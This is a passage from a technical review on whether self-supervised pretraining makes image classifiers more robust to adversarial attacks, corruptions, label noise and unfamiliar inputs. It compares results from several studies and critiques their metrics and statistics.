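All of that pretraining used ImageNet's labels. The claim about self-supervision came later the same year, from Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019), in *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*. They borrowed rotation prediction from Gidaris and colleagues, but in most of their experiments they did not pretrain with it. One network learned two tasks at the same time. Its usual head predicted the class, and a second head, working from the same representation, predicted the rotation. With $\tilde{x}$ for an image after a PGD attack, the training loss was

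$$L = L_{\text{class}}(\tilde{x}, y) + \lambda\, L_{\text{rotation}}(\tilde{x}), \qquad \lambda = 0.5.$$

The attack was designed to raise both terms during training but targeted only the classifier during testing. With changes of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, adversarial accuracy rose from 44.8% to 50.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 84.2% to 83.5%. A 100-step attack gave the same figures as a 20-step one. SPSA, a gradient-free attack, was no more effective, so the gain probably isn't an artefact of gradients that make PGD less effective.

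Rotation prediction adds much less to a stronger defence. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that penalises a network for changing its prediction when an attack changes the image. Adding rotation prediction to TRADES gained 1.22 points. The combination scored 7.79 points above standard adversarial training, so TRADES alone scored about 6.6 points above it, more than the 5.6 points gained by adding rotation prediction to standard adversarial training. A better supervised loss can therefore provide most of the protection against attacks that rotation prediction does.

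For the corruption tests, Hendrycks and colleagues trained without adversarial examples. Self-supervision raised accuracy across 19 types of corruption from 72.3% to 76.9%. The largest gains were for Gaussian noise (11.6 points) and glass blur (11.4 points), and accuracy fell slightly only for JPEG compression. They describe clean accuracy as maintained, but it rose from 94.7% to 95.5%. The network made 15% fewer errors on clean images and 17% fewer on corrupted ones. A network that had only become a better classifier might show much the same pattern, so this result is weak evidence that self-supervision improves robustness beyond its effect on accuracy. That objection doesn't apply to the adversarial result, because clean accuracy fell in that test.

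Only the label-noise experiment used self-supervision as pretraining. The network trained for 100 epochs on rotation prediction alone, then for 40 on rotation prediction and classification together. Averaged over the 11 noise strengths, its error was 21.8% on CIFAR-10 and 47.4% on CIFAR-100, compared with 27.4% and 52.6% for normal training. Rotation prediction also helped when combined with Gold Loss Correction, which uses a few labels known to be right to estimate how the others were corrupted. The combination had an error of 10.5% with 5% trusted labels, while the correction alone had an error of 11.6% with 10%.

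When all the labels were correct, however, the network with rotation prediction had an error rate 1.3 points higher on CIFAR-10 and 2.3 points higher on CIFAR-100. Longer fine-tuning would have closed this gap, but the network would also have memorised more of the wrong labels. The supervised pretraining in the earlier study lowered a nearly identical measure by 12.8 points, more than twice the reduction from rotation prediction, but it used over a million extra labelled images, while rotation prediction used only CIFAR's own.

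### Detecting unfamiliar images

The second half of the self-supervision paper uses the rotation head to detect unfamiliar images. A network that has learned to predict the rotation of cars and dogs should do worse on objects it has never seen. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore rotate each test image to all four orientations and add the rotation loss to the anomaly score. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, this raised the average AUROC over eight kinds of unfamiliar images from 91.4% to 96.2%. The gain was larger for house numbers (91.9% to 98.9%) and smaller for CIFAR-100 (87.2% to 90.9%), whose images look most like the known ones.

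The published results compare the usual score on a normal network with the new score on a jointly trained one, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from a better representation. One of the paper's NeurIPS reviewers (2019) asked how well the ordinary highest class probability would work instead of the rotation outputs.

A harder test trains the network on only one CIFAR-10 class, such as horses, and treats the other nine as unfamiliar. A self-supervised network that predicted shifts as well as rotations, without class labels, had a mean AUROC of 90.1%. A supervised network trained to separate the one class from a large collection of other photographs scored 87.3%, and combining the two approaches gave 95.6%. The supervised network did better on some classes, such as airplanes, where it scored 87.6% and the self-supervised network scored 77.5%. IIC, a self-supervised method that trains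 for invariance to rotation and other geometric changes, scored 67.4%, while rotation prediction alone reached 83.3%. For this task, it seems to matter whether an objective trains the network to detect an image's orientation or to ignore it.

On 30 ImageNet classes, the self-supervised detector's reported lead is much larger. It scored 85.7%, while the supervised detector scored 56.1%, barely better than chance. Predicting rotations alone gave 65.3%, and also predicting shifts raised this to 77.9%. The 85.7% figure also includes self-attention, a change to the architecture that lets the network compare distant parts of an image. The paper reports no result for a supervised detector with self-attention, so it is fairer to compare 56.1% with 65.3% or 77.9%.

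### Whether rotation prediction teaches shape

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that rotation prediction helps because it requires the network to use shape. A patch of stripes may be enough to recognise a zebra, but it does not show whether the zebra is upside down. Fog or pixel noise can spoil fine texture while leaving an outline visible, so a network that relies on outlines should handle these corruptions better. After the authors' reply, a second NeurIPS reviewer wrote that it was still unclear why predicting rotations should help, and asked whether other self-supervised tasks would too.

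One experiment in the paper rules out the explanation that self-supervision helps simply because the network sees rotated images. When the researchers added rotated images to ordinary training without training the network to predict the rotation, accuracy on corrupted images fell from 72.3% to 63.7%. But this result doesn't establish that the network relies on shape.

A more direct test uses pictures with conflicting cues, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Shape bias is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either cue:

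$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}} + n_{\text{texture}}}.$$

*The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) tested whether networks pretrained on rotation prediction classify pictures by shape or by texture. Their convolutional layers were frozen, and new final layers were trained on ImageNet labels. ResNet-50 classified 14.2% of the pictures by shape and 29.8% by texture, a shape bias of 32.3%. AlexNet's shape bias was 47.0%. Both networks favored texture, even though their frozen layers had been trained only on rotation prediction.

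Evidence on other self-supervised methods is mixed. *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* (2020) found that most self-supervised networks share the strong texture bias of supervised ones. SimCLR had a weaker bias, with 58.3 to 61.2% texture decisions, but the supervised Inception-V3 was in the same range at 60.7%. *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations* (2021) found that its self-supervised models generally had a higher shape bias than its supervised baseline. Augmentations that alter an image's background raised the shape bias of every self-supervised method in that paper. This fits the view in the earlier paper that augmentations matter more for shape bias than the objective does.

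These measurements are evidence against the idea that predicting rotations forces a network to rely on shape. They leave open what happened in the 2019 experiments, because none of the networks measured had learned rotations and classes together. A proper test would vary how much such a network relies on shape and measure whether its robustness changes with it.

### Self-supervised pretraining against attacks

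Since the 2019 adversarial result came from joint training, it left open whether self-supervised pretraining would work as well. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness*, tried it with three tasks: rotation prediction, jigsaw puzzles, and Selfie, in which the network picks the patch that belongs in a hidden part of the image. They pretrained with and without attacks, fine-tuned with and without attacks, and used CIFAR-10 throughout. These are the results for rotation prediction when they fine-tuned the whole network:

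| Pretraining | Fine-tuning | Clean accuracy (%) | Adversarial accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary | 94.24 | 0.00 |
| None | Adversarial | 84.72 | 47.22 |
| Ordinary rotation | Ordinary | 95.45 | 0.00 |
| Ordinary rotation | Adversarial | 86.66 | 50.95 |
| Adversarial rotation | Ordinary | 94.79 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial rotation | Adversarial | 85.66 | 50.40 |

Fine-tuning the whole network without adversarial examples left adversarial accuracy at zero, regardless of the pretraining. Freezing the adversarially pretrained layers and training the rest normally raised it to 18.22%. With adversarial fine-tuning, self-supervised pretraining added about 3 or 4 percentage points to adversarial accuracy and roughly halved the number of epochs the network needed.

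Chen and colleagues present their method as adversarial pretraining, and their headline gain of 3.83 points comes from adversarial Selfie. But ordinary Selfie pretraining already gained 3.20 points, and for rotation and jigsaw, adding attacks to pretraining slightly lowered final adversarial accuracy. These results conflict with the supervised study, in which pretraining without attacks did not help much. Differences in fine-tuning may explain the conflict. The supervised study used only five epochs of adversarial fine-tuning at a low learning rate, which leaves little time to acquire robustness that pretraining has not supplied. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned for far longer.

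They also compared adversarial rotation pretraining with the joint loss from 2019. Pretraining gave 1.97 points more clean accuracy but 0.74 points less accuracy under PGD. It did better against all 12 kinds of attack not used to train either network, by 1.03 to 6.53 points.

In *On visual self-supervision and its effect on model robustness*, Kucer, Oyen and Kenyon (2021) returned to joint training and asked where in the procedure the rotation loss has to go. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 against attacks of up to 8/255 and tested it against weaker and stronger ones.

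| Training | Clean (%) | 4/255 (%) | 8/255 (%) | 10/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 85.46 | 66.98 | 44.69 | 34.60 |
| With rotation loss on clean images | 86.59 | 68.71 | 44.51 | 33.89 |
| With rotation loss on attacked images, attack aimed at the class loss | 86.24 | 68.96 | 45.77 | 35.54 |
| With rotation loss on attacked images, attack aimed at both losses | 84.61 | 68.61 | 48.11 | 38.76 |

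Rotation prediction on clean images made the network more accurate on clean and weakly attacked images, but did not help against full-strength attacks. If rotation prediction worked by teaching shape, it should have helped somewhat there too. The network gained more than 3 points at 8/255 only when the training attack also tried to confuse the rotation head. Kucer and colleagues explain this as a kind of ensemble training, in which the network learns to withstand attacks on several tasks at once. Their account fits these figures better than the shape account does, but it conflicts with an ablation in the 2019 paper, where results were similar whether or not the training attack targeted the rotation head. The two implementations differ in details such as whether the network sees all four rotations of an image at each step or only one.

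The reviewer had asked about other tasks, and replacing rotations with jigsaw puzzles gave 47.57% accuracy at 8/255. Pretraining contributed less. Before standard adversarial training, one version of adversarial rotation pretraining raised accuracy from 44.01% to 45.91%, and another gave 43.70%. When the training itself included rotation prediction with attacks on both losses, pretraining brought no improvement. The baseline without pretraining scored 44.69% in one comparison and 44.01% in another, so differences of less than a point may well be due to chance.

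Attacking both losses during training, which gave the most resistance to attacks, also gave the lowest accuracy on corrupted images. This was measured in networks trained against a different kind of attack, one that limits the total size of the change rather than the change to each pixel. Their accuracy on corrupted images was 78.36% without self-supervision. Adding the rotation loss on clean images raised it to 80.23%, while attacking both losses lowered it to 76.52%. A developer would therefore have to know whether attacks or ordinary corruption matters more before deciding how to add the rotation loss.

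### Label noise with newer objectives

Self-supervised pretraining should help when some labels are wrong, because it doesn't use labels. Szczeinca, Pellegrino and Fieguth (2025) tested this with newer methods in *Pre-Train To Gain*. They pretrained a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs on the training images without labels, then trained it for 10 epochs on the same images with their noisy labels. The table gives accuracy on correctly labelled CIFAR-10 test images. The ImageNet column is for a network that started from ImageNet weights instead.

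| Wrong labels | From scratch (%) | SimCLR pretraining (%) | ImageNet weights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.27 | 88.63 | 89.43 |
| 40% | 73.00 | 82.76 | 81.88 |
| 60% | 59.50 | 77.50 | 74.02 |
| 80% | 27.28 | 57.16 | 33.67 |

The lead over training from scratch grows from about 5 points with correct labels to 30 when four fifths are wrong. Barlow Twins, which trains a network to give two views of an image matching vectors whose entries don't duplicate one another, gave similar gains. ImageNet weights gained 14.5 points over a random start at 60% noise, although Szczeinca and colleagues say they offer little or no advantage under heavy noise. Seven self-supervised objectives all helped a vision transformer, a different type of network, on satellite photographs. At 40% noise they reached 92.2% to 96.2%, against 83.2% from scratch. They included masked reconstruction and DINO, so the benefit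 does not seem to depend on any one objective.

Ten epochs is a short training run, and 83.27% is low for CIFAR-10 with correct labels, so some of the pretrained networks' lead at every noise level comes from their extra training. The researchers checked this by extending the supervised stage to 100 epochs on CIFAR-100 with 60% wrong labels. The network trained from scratch improved for a while, then lost accuracy quickly as it memorised the labels. The pretrained network reached a higher peak and declined more slowly.

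Pretraining helps much less when the labeling errors come from human annotators than when they are random. On a version of CIFAR-10 with about 40% annotation errors, SimCLR pretraining raised accuracy from 72.73% to 78.71%, a gain of 6.0 points. Random errors at the same rate had produced a gain of 9.8 points, and correct labels 5.4. On CIFAR-100, the gain was similarly close to that with correct labels, at 3.7 points for human errors and 3.2 for correct labels. The runs with human errors used 50 epochs of pretraining instead of 100, but 50 epochs gives most of the benefit. Pretraining still helps in these cases, mainly by making the network more accurate in general. It likely helps less with human errors because annotators tend to confuse similar-looking classes, and a self-supervised encoder may also place those classes close together.

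### Joint training or pretraining

Most of the 2019 experiments thus applied the self-supervised loss at a different stage of training than most uses of self-supervision do today. *Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (Munia, Nayla and colleagues, 2026) compared joint training with pretraining for eight objectives. On CIFAR-10 with all labels available, joint training was more accurate for all eight. For rotation prediction, joint training reached 83.9% accuracy and pretraining reached 59.3%. Under mild noise, the figures were 75.8% and 50.3%, but under strong noise pretraining was more accurate, at 22.5% against 17.8%.

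Those gaps overstate the advantage of joint training, because after pretraining the researchers trained only a linear probe, whereas in joint training the labels could change the whole network. With SimCLR, both approaches kept 99% of their clean accuracy under mild noise, so joint training was more accurate there but not more robust. The researchers call the noise adversarial, but the jointly trained SimCLR network still classified 81.7% of the mildly noisy images correctly, far more than any network in the earlier papers did under PGD at 8/255, so the test is probably closer to a measure of corruption accuracy. The CIFAR-10 comparison also has no network trained on labels alone, so it can't show that self-supervision improved robustness.

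The ranking of methods often changes on other data. Munia and colleagues trained classifiers on photographs from natural disasters and tested them on a separate collection. With a tenth of the labels, SimCLR pretraining scored 80.4% on the new collection, compared with 67.7% for joint training.

The pretraining part of the 2019 claim has held up best. Learning from images before seeing their labels makes a network less vulnerable to wrong labels, especially when the errors are random and frequent. Self-supervision can also add a few points of adversarial accuracy if the network is adversarially trained as well. The evidence that self-supervision improves robustness more broadly comes mostly from work with rotation prediction, small images and joint training, none of which is typical of the encoders that developers now reuse. Large comparisons of existing models test the broader claim on those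 encoders.

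## Comparing pretraining methods on many metrics at once

A training change that helps with one kind of failure can make another worse, which a single metric can miss. Mixup, for example, trains a network on blends of two images and their labels. On CIFAR-100, it lowers RMS calibration error on corrupted images from 31.2% to 13.0%, but the average AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images falls from 77.7% to 71.7%.

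These figures come from *PIXMIX*, in which Hendrycks and colleagues evaluated augmentations on five safety metrics together. They objected that in earlier work, including their own two papers from 2019, pretraining and self-supervision helped with some safety goals, but researchers had to change the method for each goal. They wanted a Pareto improvement, which makes some metrics better and none worse. Their augmentation mixes training photographs with fractals and with synthetic images that strongly activate neurons in other networks, without changing the label.

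On CIFAR-100, this augmentation lowered the error on corrupted images from 50.0% to 30.5% and the calibration error to 8.1%, and raised the AUROC to 89.3%. The error under attack fell only from 96.8% to 92.9%. On ImageNet, the same attack reduced every method's accuracy to zero. The result also depends on the pictures used for augmentation. With FractalDB, an existing set of black-and-white fractals, the error under attack rose to 98.2%, worse than without augmentation.

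### 326 image models in matched groups

*PIXMIX* changes one part of training and leaves the objective alone. Hesse and colleagues instead took 326 existing image models and scored each on nine dimensions. Six are clean accuracy, the three robustness ratios (accuracy on harder images divided by clean accuracy), calibration error and class balance. The other three are shape bias, the number of parameters and object focus, which measures how little a model depends on the background:

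$$\text{object focus} = 1 - (A_{\text{same}} - A_{\text{random}}).$$

Here $A_{\text{same}}$ is the accuracy after swapping each image's background for one from another image of the same class, and $A_{\text{random}}$ is the accuracy after swapping it for one from a random class. A score of 0.93 means the model loses 7 points of accuracy when backgrounds come from random classes instead of the same class.

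For a fair comparison, the researchers matched each model with a supervised one of the same or nearly the same architecture. The table gives group averages, with the supervised average before each arrow. Bold marks differences with $p < 0.05$, meaning a gap this large would arise less than 5% of the time if the methods did not really differ.

| Measure | Self-supervised, linear probe (13 pairs) | Self-supervised, fine-tuned (25 pairs) | Vision-language, zero-shot (24 pairs) | Adversarial training (11 pairs) |
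|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 0.81 → 0.75 | 0.81 → **0.84** | 0.81 → **0.74** | 0.82 → **0.74** |
| Adversarial robustness | 0.20 → **0.10** | 0.16 → **0.24** | 0.18 → 0.10 | 0.12 → **0.52** |
| Corruption robustness | 0.66 → 0.61 | 0.67 → 0.73 | 0.62 → 0.60 | 0.66 → 0.62 |
| Distribution-shift robustness | 0.58 → 0.59 | 0.58 → **0.73** | 0.56 → **1.00** | 0.60 → 0.63 |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.0047 → 0.0029 | 0.0034 → 0.0045 | 0.0044 → **0.0337** | 0.0056 → 0.0068 |
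| Class balance | 0.81 → 0.78 | 0.79 → **0.81** | 0.79 → **0.90** | 0.80 → 0.78 |
| Object focus | 0.93 → 0.88 | 0.93 → **0.95** | 0.93 → 0.93 | 0.94 → 0.93 |
| Shape bias | 0.34 → 0.40 | 0.38 → 0.39 | 0.35 → **0.56** | 0.29 → **0.72** |

With a linear probe, self-supervised encoders have half the adversarial robustness of supervised models. This is the only difference in the column with $p < 0.05$, and the gap shrinks to 0.08 against 0.06 under AutoAttack. The self-supervised encoders also have lower calibration error, but with $p$ between 0.05 and 0.1, that difference is suggestive at best.

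Fine-tuned encoders do better than supervised models on most of the metrics. The largest gain is under distribution shift, where scores are divided by clean accuracy. Multiplying the average score by the average clean accuracy to undo that division still leaves a gain, with roughly 0.47 for the supervised models and 0.61 for the fine-tuned ones. The gain in adversarial robustness is less certain because it disappears under AutoAttack. Calibration error is slightly higher for the fine-tuned encoders, but the difference is not significant. It also depends on how the encoder is adapted. The large DINOv2 network has a calibration error of 0.0010 with a linear probe and 0.0050 after fine-tuning.

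These averages combine objectives that behave differently. Three of the models share the ViT-B/16 transformer architecture and were trained only on ImageNet. Adversarial robustness is 0.18 for the supervised model, 0.25 for the masked autoencoder and 0.29 for DINO. Corruption robustness rises in the same order, from 0.66 to 0.71 and 0.76. Scores under distribution shift rise less, from 0.56 to 0.58 and 0.62. This gain of at most 6 points is much smaller than the average of 15 points for fine-tuned encoders, many of which had far more pretraining data.

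Vision-language models such as CLIP and SigLIP have a distribution-shift ratio of 1.00, meaning that on average they are as accurate on sketches, silhouettes and other unusual renderings as on ordinary photographs. The ratio can be this high partly because some of these test sets have far fewer classes than ImageNet. Even so, multiplying the ratio by clean accuracy gives about 0.74, compared with 0.45 for the supervised models. Of the 15 models with the highest accuracy on shifted images, 14 are vision-language models and the other is a DINOv2 network.

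Their calibration error is more than seven times that of the supervised models. The absolute values are hard to interpret, because Hesse and colleagues take the geometric mean of the ECE and an adaptive error that averages gaps over all 1,000 classes. Most of a model's class probabilities are close to zero for any one image, so the adaptive error is tiny. For example, an ECE of 0.05 and an adaptive error of 0.0004 combine to 0.0045, although an ECE of 0.05 means that confidence and accuracy differ by five percentage points on average.

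Much of the calibration problem seems to come from zero-shot use. A CLIP ViT-B/16 image encoder fine-tuned on ImageNet has a calibration error of 0.0024 and still has a distribution-shift ratio of 0.82.

Low confidence may explain both the high class balance of vision-language models and their poor calibration. Hesse and colleagues suggest a different reason for the class balance, that features learned without class labels favour no particular class. But half of their class-balance measure is the spread of average confidence across classes, and a model with low confidence everywhere has almost no spread. Suppose the class accuracies of two models both have a standard deviation of 0.15. If the class confidences of one model have a standard deviation of 0.25, its class balance is $\sqrt{0.85 \times 0.75} = 0.80$. If the other gives every class the same low confidence, its class balance is $\sqrt{0.85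 \times 1} = 0.92$, though its accuracy is no more even across classes. These results come from invented numbers, but they are close to the measured averages of 0.79 and 0.90. Reporting the accuracy half separately would show whether vision-language models are also more balanced in accuracy.

The significance tests also call for caution. Hesse and colleagues flag differences up to $p < 0.2$ and make roughly 100 comparisons, so about 20 would be flagged by chance even if no method had any effect. Several self-supervised models are also paired with the same supervised ViT-B/16, so the 25 pairs are not independent, and the true uncertainty is probably larger than the $p$-values suggest. These problems do not undermine the large effects, such as the vision-language gain under distribution shift, but they do cast doubt on a change of 0.01 or 0.02 in class balance.

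### Which metrics improve together

A developer might hope to measure one kind of robustness and infer the others. Hesse and colleagues tested this by ranking all 326 models on each dimension and computing Spearman's rank correlation. With $d_i$ for the difference between model $i$'s ranks on two dimensions, and no ties among $n$ models,

$$\rho_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

The value is 1 if the two rankings agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and $-1$ if one reverses the other.

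| | Clean accuracy | Adversarial robustness | Corruption robustness | Distribution-shift robustness | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | 0.44 | | | | |
| Corruption robustness | 0.62 | 0.01 | | | |
| Distribution-shift robustness | 0.35 | −0.08 | 0.80 | | |
| Calibration error | −0.12 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.25 | |
| Class balance | 0.53 | 0.08 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.49 |

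Models that do well on corrupted images tend to do well on shifted ones too, and more accurate models tend to be more robust even after dividing robustness by clean accuracy. Object focus, which the table omits, correlates with accuracy at 0.72. Hesse and colleagues conclude that there are few trade-offs and that a model can do well on most of these metrics at once.

Adversarial robustness is the main exception. Its correlations with corruption and distribution-shift robustness are close to zero, so a model's accuracy on foggy images barely predicts its accuracy under attack. Calibration is also an exception, because models that are more robust to distribution shift tend to have slightly higher calibration error, as the vision-language models do.

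Correlations also depend on which models are in the pool. Among convolutional networks, adversarial robustness correlates negatively with the other two kinds of robustness, but among transformers the correlation is positive. The negative correlation appears only in convolutional networks trained on the standard ImageNet, and one training recipe may account for much of it. The recipe uses long training and heavy augmentation, and the pool includes 19 convolutional architectures trained with each of its three versions. With the longest version, average adversarial robustness rose from 0.12 to 0.47, but corruption robustness fell from 0.50 to 0.06. At 0.06, networks with 80% clean accuracy would classify only about 5% of corrupted images correctly, which is surprising enough that someone should repeat the measurement.

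The effect of adversarial training on calibration also depends on which models are compared. In a few ResNets that Hesse and colleagues chose to match an earlier study, adversarial training lowered the average ECE from 0.27 to 0.09. Across their 11 more varied model pairs, it slightly raised the combined calibration error.

### Turning nine numbers into one recommendation

Most users need one model, so Hesse and colleagues combine the dimensions into a score called QUBA, for Quality Understanding Beyond Accuracy. For a model with values $s_i$,

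$$\mathrm{QUBA} = \frac{1}{\sum_{i=1}^{9} w_i}\sum_{i=1}^{9} w_i\,\frac{s_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i},$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of dimension $i$ after removing the top and bottom tenth of the models. The sign is reversed for calibration error and parameter count, where less is better. Each kind of robustness has a weight of 1/3, object focus and shape bias have 1/2 each, and everything else has 1. An average model scores about 0.

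EVA02-B/14, a transformer trained with self-supervision and then fine-tuned, ranks first with a score of 1.08. The next four models used self-supervised or semi-supervised training (the latter combines labelled and unlabelled images). The best purely supervised model ranks eighth. ResNet-50, still one of the most popular networks, ranks 214th, and the largest original CLIP model in the pool ranks 243rd with a score of −0.65.

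CLIP ranks low mostly because of its size. It has 427 million parameters, compared with a mean of 55 million and a standard deviation of 43 million, so parameter count contributes $-(427-55)/43 = -8.7$ to its weighted sum of $6 \times (-0.65) = -3.9$. With a weight of zero on parameters, CLIP's score would rise from $-0.65$ to $(8.7 - 3.9)/5 \approx 0.95$, well above average but still behind EVA02-B/14 at about 1.44. A user with a fixed list of classes might reasonably choose that weighting, since they don't need CLIP's text encoder after computing the class vectors.

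Hesse and colleagues doubled the weight of each dimension or group of dimensions in turn. EVA02-B/14 came first under five of these weightings, which makes it a fairly safe choice. When class balance counts double, the lead goes to the Hiera models, which are self-supervised transformers trained only on the standard ImageNet. The base version has a class balance of 0.93 and a calibration error of 0.0130, about three times the mean, so its lead may again reflect low confidence more than even treatment of classes.

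Changing how one dimension is measured can matter more than changing its weight. When AutoAttack replaces FGSM and PGD, the top five models are all adversarially trained. Most models without adversarial training have almost no robustness to AutoAttack, which lowers the mean adversarial robustness to 0.04 and the standard deviation to 0.03. An adversarially trained ConvNeXt-B with a robustness of 0.72 is then almost 23 standard deviations above the mean. Even with a weight of 1/3, this contributes about 1.26 to its score of 1.45. With FGSM and PGD, it scored 0.36. Which ranking is more useful depends on whether the user expects determined attackers.

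### One training change at a time

Another large comparison appears to reach the opposite conclusion. *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso, Karamadian et al., 2023) evaluated over 500 models on three practical tasks: identifying animals in photographs from automatic cameras, classifying land use from satellite images and finding breast cancer in tissue slides. The shifted test images came from cameras, years or hospitals absent from the training data. The team measured clean accuracy, robustness to distribution shift, adversarial robustness, calibration and out-of-distribution detection, and found that these were largely independent of one another.

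Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) funded the project and published a summary for policymakers. According to this summary, almost every training change improved only one metric at a time. For example, augmentation affected robustness to distribution shift but did not clearly improve calibration or out-of-distribution detection. The most promising exception was fine-tuning a pretrained model instead of training from scratch. This raised the average of the five scores by over 10%, mainly by improving robustness, but slightly lowered clean accuracy. Pretraining on several kinds of data, such as images with text, gave the best results.

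Part of the apparent conflict comes from comparing different things. Suppose a model's score on metric $j$ is

$$m_j = b_j q + u_j,$$

where $q$ stands for anything that improves the model in general, such as more data or a larger network, and $u_j$ for whatever affects only metric $j$. If the $u_j$ are independent of $q$ and of one another, the covariance between two metrics across a pool of models is

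$$\mathrm{Cov}(m_1, m_2) = b_1 b_2 \mathrm{Var}(q).$$

In a pool that ranges from old, small networks to recent, large ones, $q$ varies a lot and the metrics correlate strongly. But a training change that acts only through $u_1$ improves $m_1$ without changing $m_2$.

In Hesse and colleagues' data, the effects of adversarial training differ from what the correlations across models would suggest. Clean accuracy and adversarial robustness correlate at 0.44 across the 326 models, but adversarial training raises adversarial robustness and lowers clean accuracy by 8 points. Shape bias and corruption robustness correlate at 0.61, yet adversarial training more than doubles shape bias without improving corruption robustness. This is further evidence against the idea that shape bias is enough to make a network robust to corruption, although adversarial training changes other features too.

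The difference between pools and interventions can't fully explain why the two studies reach different conclusions, because Corso and colleagues also measured correlations across their models. But the studies' results agree more than their conclusions suggest. Both studies measure clean accuracy, distribution-shift robustness, adversarial robustness and calibration, which form six pairs. In Hesse and colleagues' data, only two of these pairs have a favourable correlation stronger than 0.12, and both involve clean accuracy. The strongest correlations in that data, apart from the one between corruption robustness and distribution-shift robustness, involve class balance or object focus, which Corso and colleagues did not measure.

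The studies do disagree about how strongly robustness to corruption is correlated with robustness to distribution shift. Hesse and colleagues found a correlation of 0.80, while Corso and colleagues found only a weak relation between robustness to artificial corruption and robustness to new cameras, years or hospitals. The test sets probably explain the difference. Hesse and colleagues' shifted images are mostly sketches, silhouettes and stylised pictures, whereas Corso and colleagues used ordinary recordings from a new place or time. Taori and colleagues had also found that robustness to artificial corruption is a poor predictor of robustness to such natural shifts. For a hospital choosing a model for a new scanner, the lower correlation is more relevant.

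### Detecting unfamiliar images

Hesse and colleagues excluded out-of-distribution detection from their benchmark because the result depends on the detection method as well as the model. Müller and Hein (2024) measured the size of this dependence in *How to Train Your ViT for OOD Detection*. They used 296 vision transformers, all finally fine-tuned on the standard ImageNet. Of these, 222 had supervised pretraining, either on the same ImageNet or on ImageNet-21k, a larger version with about 21,000 classes. The other 74 started from CLIP.

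They compared several anomaly scores. With $h = f(x)$ for the representation and $g_c(h)$ for the score of class $c$, two of the most important are

$$s_{\text{logit}}(x) = -\max_c g_c(h), \qquad s_{\text{Mah}}(x) = \min_c\,(h-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c).$$

The max-logit score $s_{\text{logit}}$ is high when all class logits are low. The Mahalanobis distance $s_{\text{Mah}}$ is computed using only the class averages $\mu_c$ and the spread $\Sigma$ of the training representations, not the head.

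Each detector was tested on two kinds of unfamiliar images. NINCO is a hand-checked set of real photographs, some of which closely resemble ImageNet classes. Its creators had found that many older test sets contained objects from the known classes. The unit tests are synthetic noise patterns, like those a broken camera might produce, that any usable detector should reject. Müller and Hein report the false positive rate, which is the share of unfamiliar images that a detector accepts as familiar. The threshold is conventionally set so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar images.

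Pretraining on ImageNet-21k with the Mahalanobis distance gave the best results on real photographs, with false positive rates below 30% for the best models. The same pretraining with the max-logit score gave 45 to 60%. But many of the Mahalanobis detectors failed the unit tests and accepted 20 to 80% of the noise images, so a system using one of them might flag an unfamiliar animal but confidently classify noise. Max-logit detectors rejected nearly all of the noise images.

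Whether a model failed depended on small training details. For most ImageNet-21k models, fine-tuning with a learning rate of 0.01 gave a false positive rate near zero on the unit tests. With a learning rate of 0.03, the false positive rate was never below 30%. Stronger weight decay during pretraining, which keeps the weights small, also helped. Clean accuracy did not indicate which models would fail. Some failing models were over 84% accurate, while some with about 79% accuracy passed. Müller and Hein suspect that weight decay arranges the representations in a way that suits the Mahalanobis distance and that a low learning rate preserves this arrangement.

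CLIP pretraining improved results at most slightly over training on the standard ImageNet alone. With CLIP-based models, the max-logit score worked best, while the Mahalanobis distance often accepted over 90% of unfamiliar images. The Mahalanobis distance may have done poorly because it depends on the lengths of vectors as well as the angles between them, while CLIP's loss depends only on the angles. A benchmark that used one detector for all models would therefore favour some kinds of pretraining over others. The study included no encoders from DINO or masked autoencoders, so its results can't be used to rank self-supervised objectives that use images alone.

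### CLIP and DINOv2 under everyday edits

Accuracy and detection scores both depend on a head or a detector. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, measured the representation directly. They applied nine common changes, including JPEG compression, blur and fog, at several strengths and recorded how far the image's vector moved. If $P(x,k)$ is image $x$ after a change of strength $k$, and all vectors have length 1, their measure is the radius of the smallest ball that contains every version's vector:

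$$r(x) = \min_c \max_k \lVert f(P(x,k)) - c \rVert_2.$$

A radius of 0 means that the representation is invariant to the change. The maximum is 1.

DINOv2 was more stable than CLIP under six of the nine image changes, including contrast adjustment and Gaussian noise. The versions compared had the same architecture and size, ViT-L/14. On ImageNet photographs, JPEG compression gave an average radius of 0.038 for DINOv2 and 0.084 for CLIP, but defocus blur gave 0.146 for DINOv2 and 0.108 for CLIP. A developer whose cameras are often out of focus would miss this pattern if they saw only a single average across corruptions.

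The radius predicts errors reasonably well within one model. Accuracy falls roughly in a straight line as the radius grows, though defocus blur moved CLIP's vectors furthest while glass blur reduced its accuracy more. Comparing radii between models is riskier because the radius doesn't account for how far apart a model places different images. A shift of 0.1 does little harm if other classes are far away but may change the answer if they are close.

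Liu and colleagues also report accuracy, but for a zero-shot CLIP ViT-L/14 and a larger DINOv2 with a linear probe. Averaged over the nine changes, CLIP lost 4.5 points on ImageNet and DINOv2 lost 1.9. On Food101, a set of photographs of dishes, CLIP lost 6.1 points and DINOv2 lost 4.8. The models also differ in size and type of head, so these gaps can't be credited to DINOv2's objective.

The larger DINOv2 model was more stable than the smaller one under every change, while larger CLIP models were generally less stable than smaller ones. This comparison uses one pair of DINOv2 models and two pairs of CLIP models. The families also differ in their training data, since DINOv2 learned from 142 million images without captions.

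## Objective, data, scale or chance

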